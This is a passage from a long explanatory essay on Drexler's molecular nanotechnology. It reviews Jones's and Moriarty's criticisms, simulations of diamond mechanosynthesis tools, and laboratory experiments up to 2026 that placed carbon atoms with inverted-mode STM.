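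Drexler did not think the first machines would need such reliability. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the minimal assembler from *Nanosystems*, a device about 100 nm across with roughly 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It could tolerate an error rate of one in 100 million operations. At that rate, if it placed its atoms one at a time, it would make an average of 0.2 errors while copying itself, so about four copies in five would be perfect.

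Even at the better error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, about 50 billion of the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of carbon would be misplaced. Radiation would cause further damage over time. The science encyclopaedia AccessScience gives the standard answer of making parts large enough to tolerate some damage, or including spares. It adds that an aluminium layer a quarter of a micrometre thick would protect the machinery from full sunlight.

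These error rates are less certain than the ones for position. Anyone can check the stiffness of a diamond rod, but the energy barriers depend on the particular tool and surface. In 1992 Drexler had to estimate most of them from related molecules and simplified models, and detailed simulations of individual reactions came later.

### A kilogram an hour

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler thought "physically possible and practically realizable" (reproduced in Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*). The list includes positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nm, performing more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second per device, and assembling a kilogram of objects in under 10,000 seconds.

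A small machine would not need to move fast to perform a million operations a second, because its parts have only short distances to cover. A tool that moves 10 nm in a microsecond travels at one centimetre per second.

The book's example factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes a product weighing about 1 kg and measuring about 20 cm across in about an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that the factory first sorts and orients the molecules. Tiny mill-like mechanisms then join them into blocks, and larger manipulators join the blocks. The factory has ten stages, each with bigger machines that assemble bigger components than the stage before.

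Placing 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in an hour takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices, each placing a million atoms a second. If each device were an arm of 4 million atoms, all of them together would weigh about a gram. The arms also need supports, power, cooling and control, but a desktop factory would weigh far more than a gram, which leaves plenty of mass for these. If mechanosynthesis works as reliably as Drexler assumed, his claims about speed follow fairly easily.

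Heat limits the factory more tightly. Moving parts lose energy by setting off vibrations in the surrounding solid. This drag is roughly proportional to speed, so designers can usually reduce the loss by slowing the parts down: a movement that takes twice as long wastes half as much energy. The logic gates on Drexler's list each dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, about a quarter of k_BT. Thermodynamics allows this if the gates mostly work without erasing information, because erasing one bit must release at least 0.69 k_BT as heat.

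Some of the figures on the list are consistent with each other. A parallel computer that performs 10²¹ instructions per second, at 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, would use 100,000 watts. Drexler thought he could remove that much heat from a cubic centimetre at room temperature. But the listed electric motors convert 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, or a billion watts per cubic centimetre, so a solid block of them would overheat unless they wasted less than one part in 10,000 of their power. These figures are limits for separate devices, and a factory could not reach all of them in the same place at once.

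### Jones's case for soft machines

Richard Jones, the physicist who found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, still argued in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) that its machines were the wrong kind. According to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones agrees with Drexler that the molecular machinery in cells proves a powerful nanotechnology is possible. But he thinks the cells' machinery works so well because it suits the physics of warm water at that scale, which is very different from the physics of steel machine tools.

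The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises the physics he had in mind as low Reynolds numbers, Brownian motion and strong surface forces. The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia with the viscosity (thickness) of the surrounding fluid. For something 100 nm across moving through water at a millimetre per second, it is about 0.0001, so the object stops almost immediately when nothing is pushing it. Brownian motion is the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them.

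Cells use the jostling. In a Brownian motor, heat shakes a part back and forth, and a chemical fuel such as ATP changes the motor's shape so that the part slips forwards more easily than back. Relying on random motion works well only over short distances. A typical protein drifts 10 nm in about half a microsecond, but takes 10,000 times as long to drift 100 times as far. Biological parts also drift about until they meet and stick, so they need no arm to carry them. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones said he was more optimistic about "soft" routes such as building with DNA than about machines based on mechanical engineering.

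Drexler's side has a good answer on viscosity, because a nanofactory that operates in a vacuum has no water inside it. The objection applies much better to a robot swimming in the blood. Defenders can also say that nature's use of one approach does not rule out another, and that cells have never had a vacuum to work in. Jones also complained that the proposals concentrated on systems that make things at the expense of systems that do things. A reply in Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* argues that people need better manufacturing to build the systems that do things. That would make a nanofactory worth wanting, but it is hardly evidence that one would work.

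The case for soft machines therefore shows that a well-tested alternative exists. To show that rigid machines would fail, Jones needed more specific problems, and he listed six in his blog post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

### Surfaces that rearrange

Atoms at the surface of a solid lack neighbours on one side, so some of their bonds have nothing to attach to. On many clean surfaces, the atoms shift and bond to each other instead, which is called reconstruction. Jones pointed out that people had designed molecular gears with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and none of them is too distorted. This assumption is least safe for small, strained parts that are mostly surface. Some small diamond clusters, for example, are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon.

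The usual reply is that a part does not have to be in its most stable form. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but diamond rings last because the barrier to turning into graphite is very high. Jones accepted that such parts would work if the barriers were high enough at the temperatures the parts would face. Designers can also attach hydrogen to the finished surface to use up its spare bonds. Hydrogen gives less protection during construction, because a tool can add atoms only where the surface is bare. One reader who believed in molecular manufacturing agreed with Jones that reconstruction would eliminate many useful structures, but thought a graphite coat might sometimes be an advantage.

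This seems to be Jones's best objection. A safety margin on stiffness or speed doesn't help if a gear's teeth have changed shape. Answering him requires quantum-chemical calculations for the actual parts, which he asked for. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with the criticisms in Jones's book, and names positional uncertainty, the feasibility of mechanosynthesis and error correction. He may be right about positional uncertainty, but a general treatment of surface stability can't show whether a particular gear would keep its shape.

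### Friction and simulated bearings

Jones also worried that thermal motion would ruin the close fits that machinery depends on. He agreed that Drexler had the right framework for calculating this, but objected that Drexler had applied it in detail only to the tip of a positioning arm, while in a real machine every gear, axle and mounting would wobble. Simulations of molecular machines usually leave out some of this motion by fixing some atoms in place. The reply is mostly the earlier one about stiffness, which is a good answer for a single part, but a long train of parts needs its own simulation, with mountings that move.

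Strong surface forces are less of a problem than they seem, because surfaces that stick together can still slide past each other. Molecules attract each other at close range, so two smooth faces in contact can be hard to pull apart, and many very small silicon machines fail because their parts stick. But the faces slide easily if the attraction is nearly the same at every position. This happens when the atoms on the two faces have different spacings, because the variations in attraction mostly cancel. Jones accepted that clean diamond surfaces probably have very low friction by ordinary standards, especially when their atoms don't line up.

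He doubted that friction would be low enough. He found Drexler's estimates in *Nanosystems* much too low where he could compare them with simulations of sliding diamond surfaces, such as one that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992. A nanofactory has an enormous area of internal surface, so even modest friction could heat it, and heat makes every problem of chemical stability worse.

Later simulations suggest that some joints would have very little friction. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, studied a hypothetical rotor that turns on single carbon–carbon bonds inside a rigid diamondoid housing. Friction this low is hard to measure in a simulation, because a computer can follow the atoms for only a few nanoseconds or so, and the rotor barely slows down in that time. Spinning it much faster would make the drag easier to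 see, but would distort the parts and exaggerate the energy losses.

Hogg and colleagues got round this by measuring the jitter. The collisions that slow a rotor down also jostle it at random, and physics fixes the relation between the two. If γ is the rate at which the rotor loses its spin, J its moment of inertia and σ the strength of the random jostling, then

σ² = 2k_BT J γ.

A short simulation is enough to measure σ, and γ can be calculated from it. The test case was a carbon nanotube spinning inside a slightly larger one, a device that experimenters have built. A one-nanosecond simulation of the tube slowing down gave a γ of about 0.40 per nanosecond. The jitter method gave 0.45 from simulations a tenth as long, a difference well within the uncertainty.

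They found a drag coefficient of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s for the diamondoid joint at 300 K, and one 120 times as large for the nested nanotubes. At a billion turns a second, the diamondoid joint would lose about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules per turn, or one five-thousandth of k_BT. A trillion of them at that speed would together give off less than a thousandth of a watt.

This is good evidence that friction need not be a general obstacle, though Hogg worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler had been a research fellow. The result doesn't fully resolve Jones's objection. A joint that turns on one bond avoids the large sliding surfaces he worried about, but it can carry only a small load, and many machines would still need gears and sleeves. Other researchers have simulated meshing nanotube gears and a molecular planetary gear. Hogg and colleagues also held some atoms fixed, a practice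 Jones had criticized in others' work, and they started from a finished joint that nobody knows how to make.

### Motors and contamination

The motor in *Nanosystems* is clever but described only in outline. It works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, using electric charge to drive a rotor. Electrons get on and off the rotor by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them cross a small gap. Jones objected that Drexler had not specified the materials, that any metal surfaces might well rearrange, and that the tunnelling current depends exponentially on the width of the gap. The sensitivity to gap width looks manageable. Tunnelling currents typically change about tenfold for every 0.1 nm, so a wobble of 0.02 nm changes the current by about 60 percent, and a motor could average that out. The objection about materials is harder to answer without a detailed design. One of Jones's readers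 suggested a simpler actuator that flips a lever between two positions. Drexler had also considered sending power and instructions to early machines as sound waves, so that they wouldn't need a motor.

Contamination may be more serious. Drexler's machines need an interior with no stray molecules, because a water or oxygen molecule could react with a tool and destroy it. But a factory has to take in raw materials and let out products, and Jones remarked that anyone who has used a vacuum system knows the openings cause all the trouble. *Nanosystems* proposes a molecular mill whose pockets bind the wanted molecule and carry it through a wall. The main argument for this design was that cells already have selective pumps. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that a calcium pump can still work if some of the wrong ions get through.

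Drexler's answer was to put several sorting stages in a row. If each lets through one unwanted molecule in 1,000, five let through one in 10¹⁵. But this multiplication holds only if the stages fail independently. A contaminant that fits the first pocket will probably fit four more of the same shape, so the pockets have to differ while still accepting the right molecule. Purifying the feedstock would also help, as another reader suggested. All this seems feasible, but Jones was right that someone should design one rigid pump in full and see how much water gets in.

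### Missing parts and missing steps

Jones likened his list to a referee's report on a proposed $50 million development programme. He would reject the proposal, but award $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. That seems about the right judgment of the calculations. They show that some designs are consistent with known physics if the parts are as stiff as Drexler calculated, the surfaces stay as he drew them and the reactions have the barriers he assumed. This is enough to refute the claim that heat or friction must always ruin a molecular machine. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee accepted that people could make such calculations, but doubted that they could use them to predict reliably what manufacturing systems would eventually achieve.

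A lower bound is no more reliable than the least certain part of the design. If a machine has 100 different parts and each has a 95 percent chance of working as drawn, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 percent. That figure overstates the problem, because engineers can redesign the parts that fail. But they first have to know which parts those are, and the black boxes that Jones complained of make them hard to identify. Supporters have noticed the gaps too. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which tried to fill some of them, described the earlier theoretical work as incomplete and fragmentary.

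Even a full parts list would not show how to build the first assembler, since the obvious tool for the job is another assembler. Jones did not see how anyone could follow Drexler's route from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, because the two need incompatible environments and design approaches. Drexler proposed intermediate machines that work in a solvent and build a sealed, dry space inside themselves. This outline is reasonable, but the specific reactions still have to be worked out.

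Rocketry was easier in this respect because Tsiolkovsky's successors could start with small rockets that flew badly and improve them, while a mechanosynthetic tool that fails half the time may not build anything useful. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* reports that the time needed to get from present tools to these technologies is "unknown". Drexler similarly told an interviewer that he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not how fast a research programme with a series of challenges would progress.

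## What simulations of diamond mechanosynthesis show

Ten years after *Nanosystems*, chemists could calculate the energy barriers for a particular tool on a particular piece of diamond, instead of estimating them as Drexler had. Much of this work came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000. Nearly all its members were theorists. The group estimated that they donated time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year until 2007.

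### Simulating a reaction

The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to calculate the energies and shapes of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. Tracking every electron's effect on every other is impractical for more than a few atoms, so DFT works with something much simpler, the density of electrons at each point in space. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so chemists use approximate formulas tested on known molecules.

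To simulate mechanosynthesis, a researcher chooses a small piece of diamond surface and a molecular tool (a molecule that carries a reactive group to a chosen site or removes an atom from it). The researcher fixes the top of the tool in place, lets the other atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions and records the energy, then lowers the tool slightly and repeats the calculation. If the energy rises before it falls, the height of the rise is the barrier. Raising the tool again in small steps shows whether it releases the group it carries.

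This procedure leaves out heat, so researchers also run molecular dynamics simulations, in which the atoms start with random thermal speeds and move according to the calculated forces. These runs usually cover only a few trillionths of a second.

In *Growth of (110) Diamond using pure Dicarbon*, Sternberg, Kaukonen and colleagues (2000) studied a simpler case that had no tool. They used a faster approximation to DFT to simulate pairs of carbon atoms (dimers) landing on bare diamond from a gas. The surface, which crystallographers label (110), has zigzag ridges of atoms with troughs between them. They modelled it as a slab four layers thick, which was enough because using six layers changed the atoms' positions by only about 0.0015 nm.

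A dimer that landed directly on a ridge bounced off. Anywhere else, it formed a bridge across a trough and released 8.1 eV. The barrier to moving elsewhere on the bare surface was then more than 3 eV, so at room temperature the dimer would never move from where a tool put it, which helps mechanosynthesis.

A misplaced dimer would stay too. A dimer pushed hard onto a row of six carbon atoms already on the surface could settle into a tangle of five- and seven-sided rings, which diamond does not contain. If a layer was missing only one atom, a dimer could fill the hole only by leaving its other atom sticking out, and removing that atom would take about 8 eV. So a machine that could place only dimers would need a building sequence that avoids leaving single-atom holes.

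### The germanium dimer tool

Merkle and Freitas presented a tool for placing dimers in October 2002. It is a cluster of small carbon cages, like fragments of diamond, with two corner carbons replaced by germanium atoms, which hold the dimer. Germanium bonds to carbon more weakly than carbon does, so Merkle and Freitas hoped the tool would release the dimer when withdrawn.

David Mann and colleagues tested the design on the (110) surface in 2004, along with a version that used silicon. A computational physicist describes their results in the essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The energy fell by about 3 eV as the dimer bonded to the surface, so this step was easy. Lifting the tool off and leaving the dimer behind took about 5 eV. A machine could supply that much by pulling, which would take only about 5.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of diamond. But the pull could also tear the dimer off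 the surface again, and this took less energy than leaving it there, so Smalley's sticky fingers problem was real for this tool.

In molecular dynamics simulations, the silicon tool failed every time and the germanium tool failed in four runs out of five. One success in five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent. Mann and colleagues thought the one success made sense, because the extra barrier to leaving the dimer behind was only about 1 eV and the simulated atoms had 17 eV of internal energy.

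It is unclear where the 17 eV came from, but it roughly equals the heat energy of 220 atoms at room temperature. If that is the source, the explanation seems wrong, because the heat spreads through the whole model and the few bonds that have to break contain very little of it. By the rough formula for reaction rates, an extra barrier of 1 eV would make success more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than failure. The simulated tool may have succeeded because simulated tools usually move far faster than real ones would.

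In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) tried again with silicon, germanium and tin, using DFT to calculate the forces at each step of the motion. According to the same essay, the germanium tool now left the dimer on the surface every time. Its author found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but did not know enough about how these simulations treat mechanical force to say the result was wrong. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*, Merkle noted that the 2006 paper also gave tolerances for the tool's position in each direction.

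Both results might be right for different sites. Sternberg and colleagues found that the energy binding a dimer to the surface was 8.1 eV for an isolated dimer, 10.2 eV for one that filled a two-atom gap in a row, and only 6.3 eV for one in a three-atom gap. These differences are larger than the 1 eV that decided whether Mann's tool would work. A tool that reliably releases its dimer at one site may therefore fail to release it a few atoms away, so testing it on an empty surface is not enough.

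Simulated runs also cannot show that a tool is reliable enough for a factory. To be fairly confident that it fails less than once in a million tries, a researcher would need about three million successes in a row. Five runs can be enough to expose a bad tool, but the argument that a tool is reliable has to rest on large gaps between the calculated barriers.

Two germanium tools would also tend to fuse if they met dimer to dimer, and a dimer could become useless by pulling hydrogen off a neighbouring tool. Freitas, Allis and Merkle (2007), in *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, therefore compared 24 related tools by how much energy each transfer took, what unwanted shapes the tools could fall into, how steady and slender they were, and how well they protected the dimer from hydrogen. The researchers concluded that tools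 in this family should be stable in a vacuum and able to position a dimer at room temperature.

Damian Allis and Drexler had proposed a different solution in 2005. Their tool contains only carbon and hydrogen, and holds the dimer by strained bonds. When the dimer leaves, the strain eases and the tool's remaining electrons spread around a stable ring, so the empty tool is less likely to bond to the dimer again. In theory, this addresses the cause of Mann's failures more directly than weaker germanium bonds do. But the strain makes the loaded tool harder to make.

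### Moriarty presses for a procedure

These calculations started with a finished tool on the end of a probe. Freitas (2004) proposed a way to make one in *How To Make a Nanodiamond*, and diyhpl.us' *A simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis* describes it in four steps. Chemists would make the tool molecule with a protective cap over its reactive end, attach it to a surface in the right orientation, add a handle large enough for a microscope to hold, and pull the finished tool away. They could add the handle by growing diamond from a gas, with the tool molecule as the seed, until the diamond formed an upside-down pyramid.

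Philip Moriarty, who had spent years moving single molecules with scanning probes, thought this would not work. When Chris Phoenix asked him to expand on his public criticisms, he replied in late 2004 with an eight-page letter. Richard Jones discussed the letter in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines, and published the whole 56-page correspondence in January 2005.

Moriarty doubted that the diamond would grow into a pyramid. Phoenix replied that Freitas also had a second method, in which an experimenter would lower a broken microscope tip onto the tool molecule so that the tip's unsatisfied bonds would attach to it. Phoenix conceded that the bonds would be random and the tool less stiff, but thought it would be good enough for experiments. Phoenix had cited another group's diamond growth on seed molecules as a precedent for the first method, but Moriarty noted that their crystals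 were not inverted pyramids. He also quoted Freitas's description of a tool made by the second method as "inferior", because the position, orientation and number of the attached molecules would be poorly controlled. The tool would need to be accurate to less than the width of an atom.

Their other disagreements followed a similar pattern. Phoenix had written elsewhere that if a surface Drexler proposed turned out to rearrange itself, one should "just choose a different surface". Moriarty replied that nearly all surfaces rearrange. Jones added that the more systems one has to discard, the further one gets from a machine that can build almost anything.

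Phoenix's reply is reasonable if the aim is to build one particular machine, since that would require only one good surface, and Sternberg and colleagues found that bare (110) diamond keeps its flat structure. Moriarty himself thought a few mechanosynthetic steps would be possible on hydrogen-coated diamond or silicon. But Phoenix's reply is a poor defence of the claim in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could use almost any of the reactive molecules chemists use.

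Moriarty mainly wanted a complete procedure that a laboratory could try. Jones's rough version, in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, was to remove the hydrogen from point A on a surface, fetch a building block from B, bond it at A and put hydrogen back if necessary. Moriarty's own version had seven steps and required the microscope to swap one tool for another. He asked how anyone would then find the same atom again. An instrument with two probes would avoid the swap, but he thought demonstrating even this within five years was "hopelessly optimistic".

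He was also worried about errors, since a 20 percent success rate in a simulation "does not bode well for an experiment". Phoenix had suggested that a factory might need spare parts only at larger scales, not at the level of single molecular machines. Moriarty asked whether this assumed that the chemical steps hardly ever went wrong. Phoenix's suggestion more or less depends on that assumption, since spares are useless if almost every part is defective.

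Phoenix later wrote in a comment on Soft Machines that he had probably conceded points too easily, because he had wanted to explore what was possible and had not realised that Moriarty was trying to make him concede. He was still unsure whether Freitas's proposal was as unpromising as it seemed, and mentioned a company developing a microscope with two independently movable tips. Moriarty replied that the tips, at about 10 nm in radius, were far too blunt and that the instrument was not set up to work in a vacuum.

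Moriarty told readers of Soft Machines that the exchange had made him more sceptical of Drexler's programme, but he praised Freitas for proposing something definite enough to criticise. The two agreed to continue in private as collaborators, and Moriarty said he would try one or two steps in the laboratory if someone found a plausible mechanism.

### Nine tools

Freitas and Merkle published a much fuller proposal in 2008, after three years of work. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* describes nine tools, all for use in an ultra-high vacuum. According to Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*, the tools contain only carbon, hydrogen and germanium.

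Three of the tools carry out most of the steps. One removes hydrogen atoms from the surface (abstraction), one adds them (donation), and one places dimers. The abstraction tool's tip is a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms, and the outer one has an unpaired electron that bonds strongly to hydrogen. The donation tool carries its hydrogen on a germanium atom, which holds it more weakly than the diamond will.

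The other six are auxiliary. Some are cages with a reactive carbon or germanium atom at one corner, which serve as handles. Others carry a single carbon or germanium atom with its hydrogens. Single carbons are useful because dimers alone cannot neatly fill every gap. The last tool combines two of the others and transfers hydrogen.

The patent application *Positional Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis* describes how the tools get their raw material. A tool bonds to a small molecule on a separate "presentation surface", picks it up and carries it to the workpiece. Other reactions then recharge the used tool.

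Freitas and Merkle worked out 65 reaction sequences that together could make diamond, graphene, carbon nanotubes and all nine tools, including reactions for recharging the tools. They used DFT to check the unwanted reactions they considered plausible. Smalley had doubted that such a list was possible, and Drexler had not supplied one. If the calculations are right and the reactions still work on larger structures, Smalley's last objection fails.

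The toolset paper also met several of Moriarty's demands. It specified the reactive molecules, listed the steps in order, covered possible side reactions and explained how to recharge the tools. A laboratory could test one of its reactions. The paper did much less to address the problem of changing tools, and using nine of them made that problem worse. A machine would have to return to the same atom after every change, or have several probes that could all reach it without colliding.

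### How far to trust the energies

Common versions of DFT often get reaction barriers wrong by a few tenths of an electronvolt, which is enough to make a calculated reaction rate badly wrong. So if the right reaction is favoured by 2 eV in the calculations, the prediction is probably safe, but a margin of 0.2 eV is weak evidence. More accurate methods exist, but the computing time they need rises so steeply with the number of atoms that researchers mostly apply them to small molecules that stand in for the larger structures. In 2006, for instance, Berhane Temelso and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, used high-level methods to study hydrogen abstraction from prototype hydrocarbons.

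Even ordinary DFT requires compromises. Peterson's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* reproduces the abstract of a 2010 paper by Denis Tarasov and colleagues, who calculated the shapes of the molecules with a coarse set of mathematical functions, then recalculated the energies of those shapes with a finer set. This saves a lot of time and usually works well, but any error in the shape carries over into the energy.

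A small model can also miss what happens in a larger structure. Sternberg and colleagues showed that four layers were enough for a flat surface, but a gear has edges and corners. Even on the flat surface, when rows of new atoms covered every other trough, some of the bonds beneath the rows broke and the atoms curled up into arched strips like graphene. Adding carbon to the empty troughs turned the strips back into diamond, but a tool used before that point would have been working on a very different surface from the one planned. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's publication list, the group's paper on whether tiny diamonds with ledges, steps or corners keep their shape appeared in 2012, four years after the toolset.

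The assumption that a tool arrives in exactly the right place is easier to test, because a researcher can shift or tilt the tool and rerun the calculation. Peng and colleagues had done some of this for the dimer tool. According to its abstract, the 2010 paper by Tarasov and colleagues was the first study of the best paths and the permitted range of movement for any complete reaction sequence, but it covered only recharging the abstraction tool. A similar paper on the hydrogen donation tool followed in 2013.

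The side reactions are harder to be sure about. Freitas and Merkle calculated barriers for the ones that seemed plausible to them, but nobody can do this for a reaction they haven't thought of. Molecular dynamics can reveal some unexpected reactions, but only those that happen within a few trillionths of a second. A side reaction that typically takes a millisecond would almost never appear in such a simulation, yet it would ruin about one operation in a thousand if the tool spent a microsecond at the site. Simulations that contain only a tool and a workpiece also can't show how much contamination would come from handles, seals and other surfaces in the workspace, which the Nanofactory Collaboration listed as an unsolved problem.

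In June 2008 Jones raised some of his objections again in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Freitas and Merkle, in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of them were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". This is fair in that none of the calculations revealed a physical law that forbids building diamond with tools. But a research challenge could take two years or fifty to solve. More calculation seems least likely to help with mounting the first tool, because the result depends on the disordered end of a real probe, which nobody can specify atom by atom in advance.

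Moriarty agreed to test some of the toolset's reactions. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration announced that this would be the first rigorous experimental test of specific DFT predictions about mechanosynthesis. The work began that October with $3 million in funding for five years.

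## What laboratory experiments have achieved

When Moriarty's project began, experimenters had been moving single atoms for almost twenty years. Nobody had yet built anything the way Drexler proposed, by positioning reactive molecules one at a time and bonding each to a chosen site, but several groups had managed something close to a single step of this process.

### Moving single atoms

In late 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunneling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM". They published the result in 1990. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the surface held the atoms only weakly, and they stayed in place because the experiment ran at about 4 K. The experiment showed that people could position individual atoms, but it did not form or break any covalent bonds.

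In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka broke covalent bonds with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface rather than a current. They pressed the tip lightly onto a silicon crystal to pull out one chosen atom, then pressed again to put an atom back in the hole. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues found that a tip could swap one of its atoms for a different kind of atom in the surface, and they used this to write "Si" in silicon atoms on a layer of tin at room temperature.

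These experiments showed that mechanical force can direct covalent bonding. But the experimenters could only guess how the last few atoms of the tip were arranged, and a tip could stop working if it picked up a stray atom. The surfaces also made it easier to place atoms, since a new atom can fit into a hole in a crystal in only one position.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for Moriarty's project on diamond, but the project produced none of Freitas and Merkle's reactions. His group published mainly on silicon. In 2011, for example, it reported that a push from a microscope's tip could flip a tilted pair of silicon atoms to the opposite tilt without any voltage.

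Diamond is a difficult surface to work on. Pure diamond does not conduct electricity, so an STM gets no current from it unless it contains impurities such as boron. Strong heat cleans and flattens silicon, but it tends to turn the surface of diamond into graphite. Diamond is also so hard that a careless touch damages the tip instead of the sample. The next real advance used neither a diamond surface nor a sharp tip.

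### Turning the microscope upside down

Freitas and Merkle continued their work with CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports. An undated Persian-language report by Mehr News Agency says that the government's share is $40 million of a planned $212 million over five years, and that the aim is to make documents harder to forge. If those figures are roughly right, CBN was spending about 200 times as much each year as the Nanofactory Collaboration's members had donated.

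Outsiders heard little about the work for years because the company filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles, as one of its researchers explained in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). The post announced a first preprint, which described the tool molecules. Three more preprints, released between December 2025 and June 2026, report reactions.

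All three use inverted-mode STM. An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. In inverted mode, the moving probe is broad and flat, and upright molecules on the surface below it act as the tip.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain how to make the probe. They etch a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall on a silicon chip, then heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes in a vacuum. The heat blunts the point and leaves a clean terrace tens of nanometres across, with its atoms in regular rows. A small patch of this terrace becomes the build site. The group had also tried to form such terraces by pressing probes into the surface and pulling them away under high voltage, but getting a good one that way took from a few hours to a month.

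A second piece of silicon has tool molecules scattered thinly across it. Each has about fifty atoms and is built around a rigid cage, similar to adamantane, with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs bond the cage to the silicon. The germanium holds the head, a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms with an iodine atom on the end to keep the head from reacting too early.

As the probe passes over an upright molecule, the current between them maps the probe's atoms. A nearby molecule can image the same terrace on the probe, so the experimenters can move the probe to a fresh molecule, find the same atoms and see how the previous molecule changed them.

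CBN's method solves two of the problems that Moriarty raised in 2004: finding the same atom after changing tools, and mounting a tool on a probe. The researchers change tools by moving the probe a short distance sideways, and they do not mount tools on it. Many molecules land badly, but these give poor images or none, so the researchers skip them. Moriarty was right to doubt that anyone would manage a complete sequence within five years. It took about twenty.

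To use a molecule as a tool, the operator first raises the voltage to about 4 volts, which knocks off the iodine and leaves the outer carbon with an unpaired electron. This changes the image's height and sharpness. The operator lines the tool up with the target, sets the voltage to zero, brings the two surfaces 0.2 nm closer together, separates them and takes another image. If nothing has changed, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nm deeper each time until something does. The operator then images the result with a fresh molecule.

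### Pulling off hydrogen atoms

Barrera and colleagues coated the probe's terrace with hydrogen and, at 4.4 K, removed single hydrogen atoms with the tool. The tool's exposed carbon pair is the reactive group that Freitas and Merkle chose for hydrogen abstraction in their 2008 toolset, so the experiment tested their idea, although on silicon.

The energies work much as Drexler had said they could. According to the group's DFT calculations, the hydrogen atom's energy is about 2 eV lower on the tool than on the silicon. A barrier of about 1.2 eV blocks the transfer when the surfaces are slightly too far apart, but it disappears as they approach. Heat contributes almost nothing at 4.4 K. By the rough formula for reaction rates, even a barrier of 0.02 eV would delay a reaction at that temperature by more than two centuries, though hydrogen is light enough to tunnel through the last part of its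 barrier. So mechanical positioning caused the reaction, without help from voltage.

The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it removed the chosen atom in only 20 of the 28 (71 percent). In seven trials, it removed a different atom. In the remaining trial, a tool broke and the next approach went too deep, stripping hydrogen from a large area. When the group then tried to remove a second atom across from the first, all 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 produced the intended pattern.

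The chemistry was therefore much more reliable than the aim. Thermal wobble, which dominated Drexler's calculations of positional error, can't explain the misses. At 4.4 K, even a tool with a sideways stiffness of 6 newtons per metre would wobble by about 0.003 nm, and the nearest other hydrogen atom is more than 0.2 nm away. The microscope may have drifted, or the tool may have bent as it approached. In some cases the tool may have been aimed correctly, and the dangling bond (the unsatisfied bond left by the missing hydrogen atom) may have hopped to the neighbouring silicon atom afterwards. The operator can often make it hop back.

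### Placing and lengthening carbon

Removing atoms is easier than building with them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same tool to deliver the pair of carbon atoms it carried.

The researchers first used voltage pulses to make two dangling bonds on the hydrogen-coated terrace, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. The whole procedure is therefore not purely mechanical, but they transferred the carbon at zero voltage. In their simulations, the tool's outer carbon bonds to one of the two bare silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, leaving the carbon pair standing upright. The pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, forming a bridge across the trough.

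Merkle and Freitas proposed germanium for their dimer tool in 2002 because it holds carbon weakly. The idea seems to have worked, although the bond that should break and the bond that should hold are almost equally strong according to the new calculations.

The group repeated the process with fresh tools and placed nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. The pairs survived days to weeks of imaging. The group also brought a tool up to a pair already in place, and the new carbon bonded to the old to make a chain of four atoms. To measure how reliable this was, they counted the outcomes of each step in making two such chains side by side.

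| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
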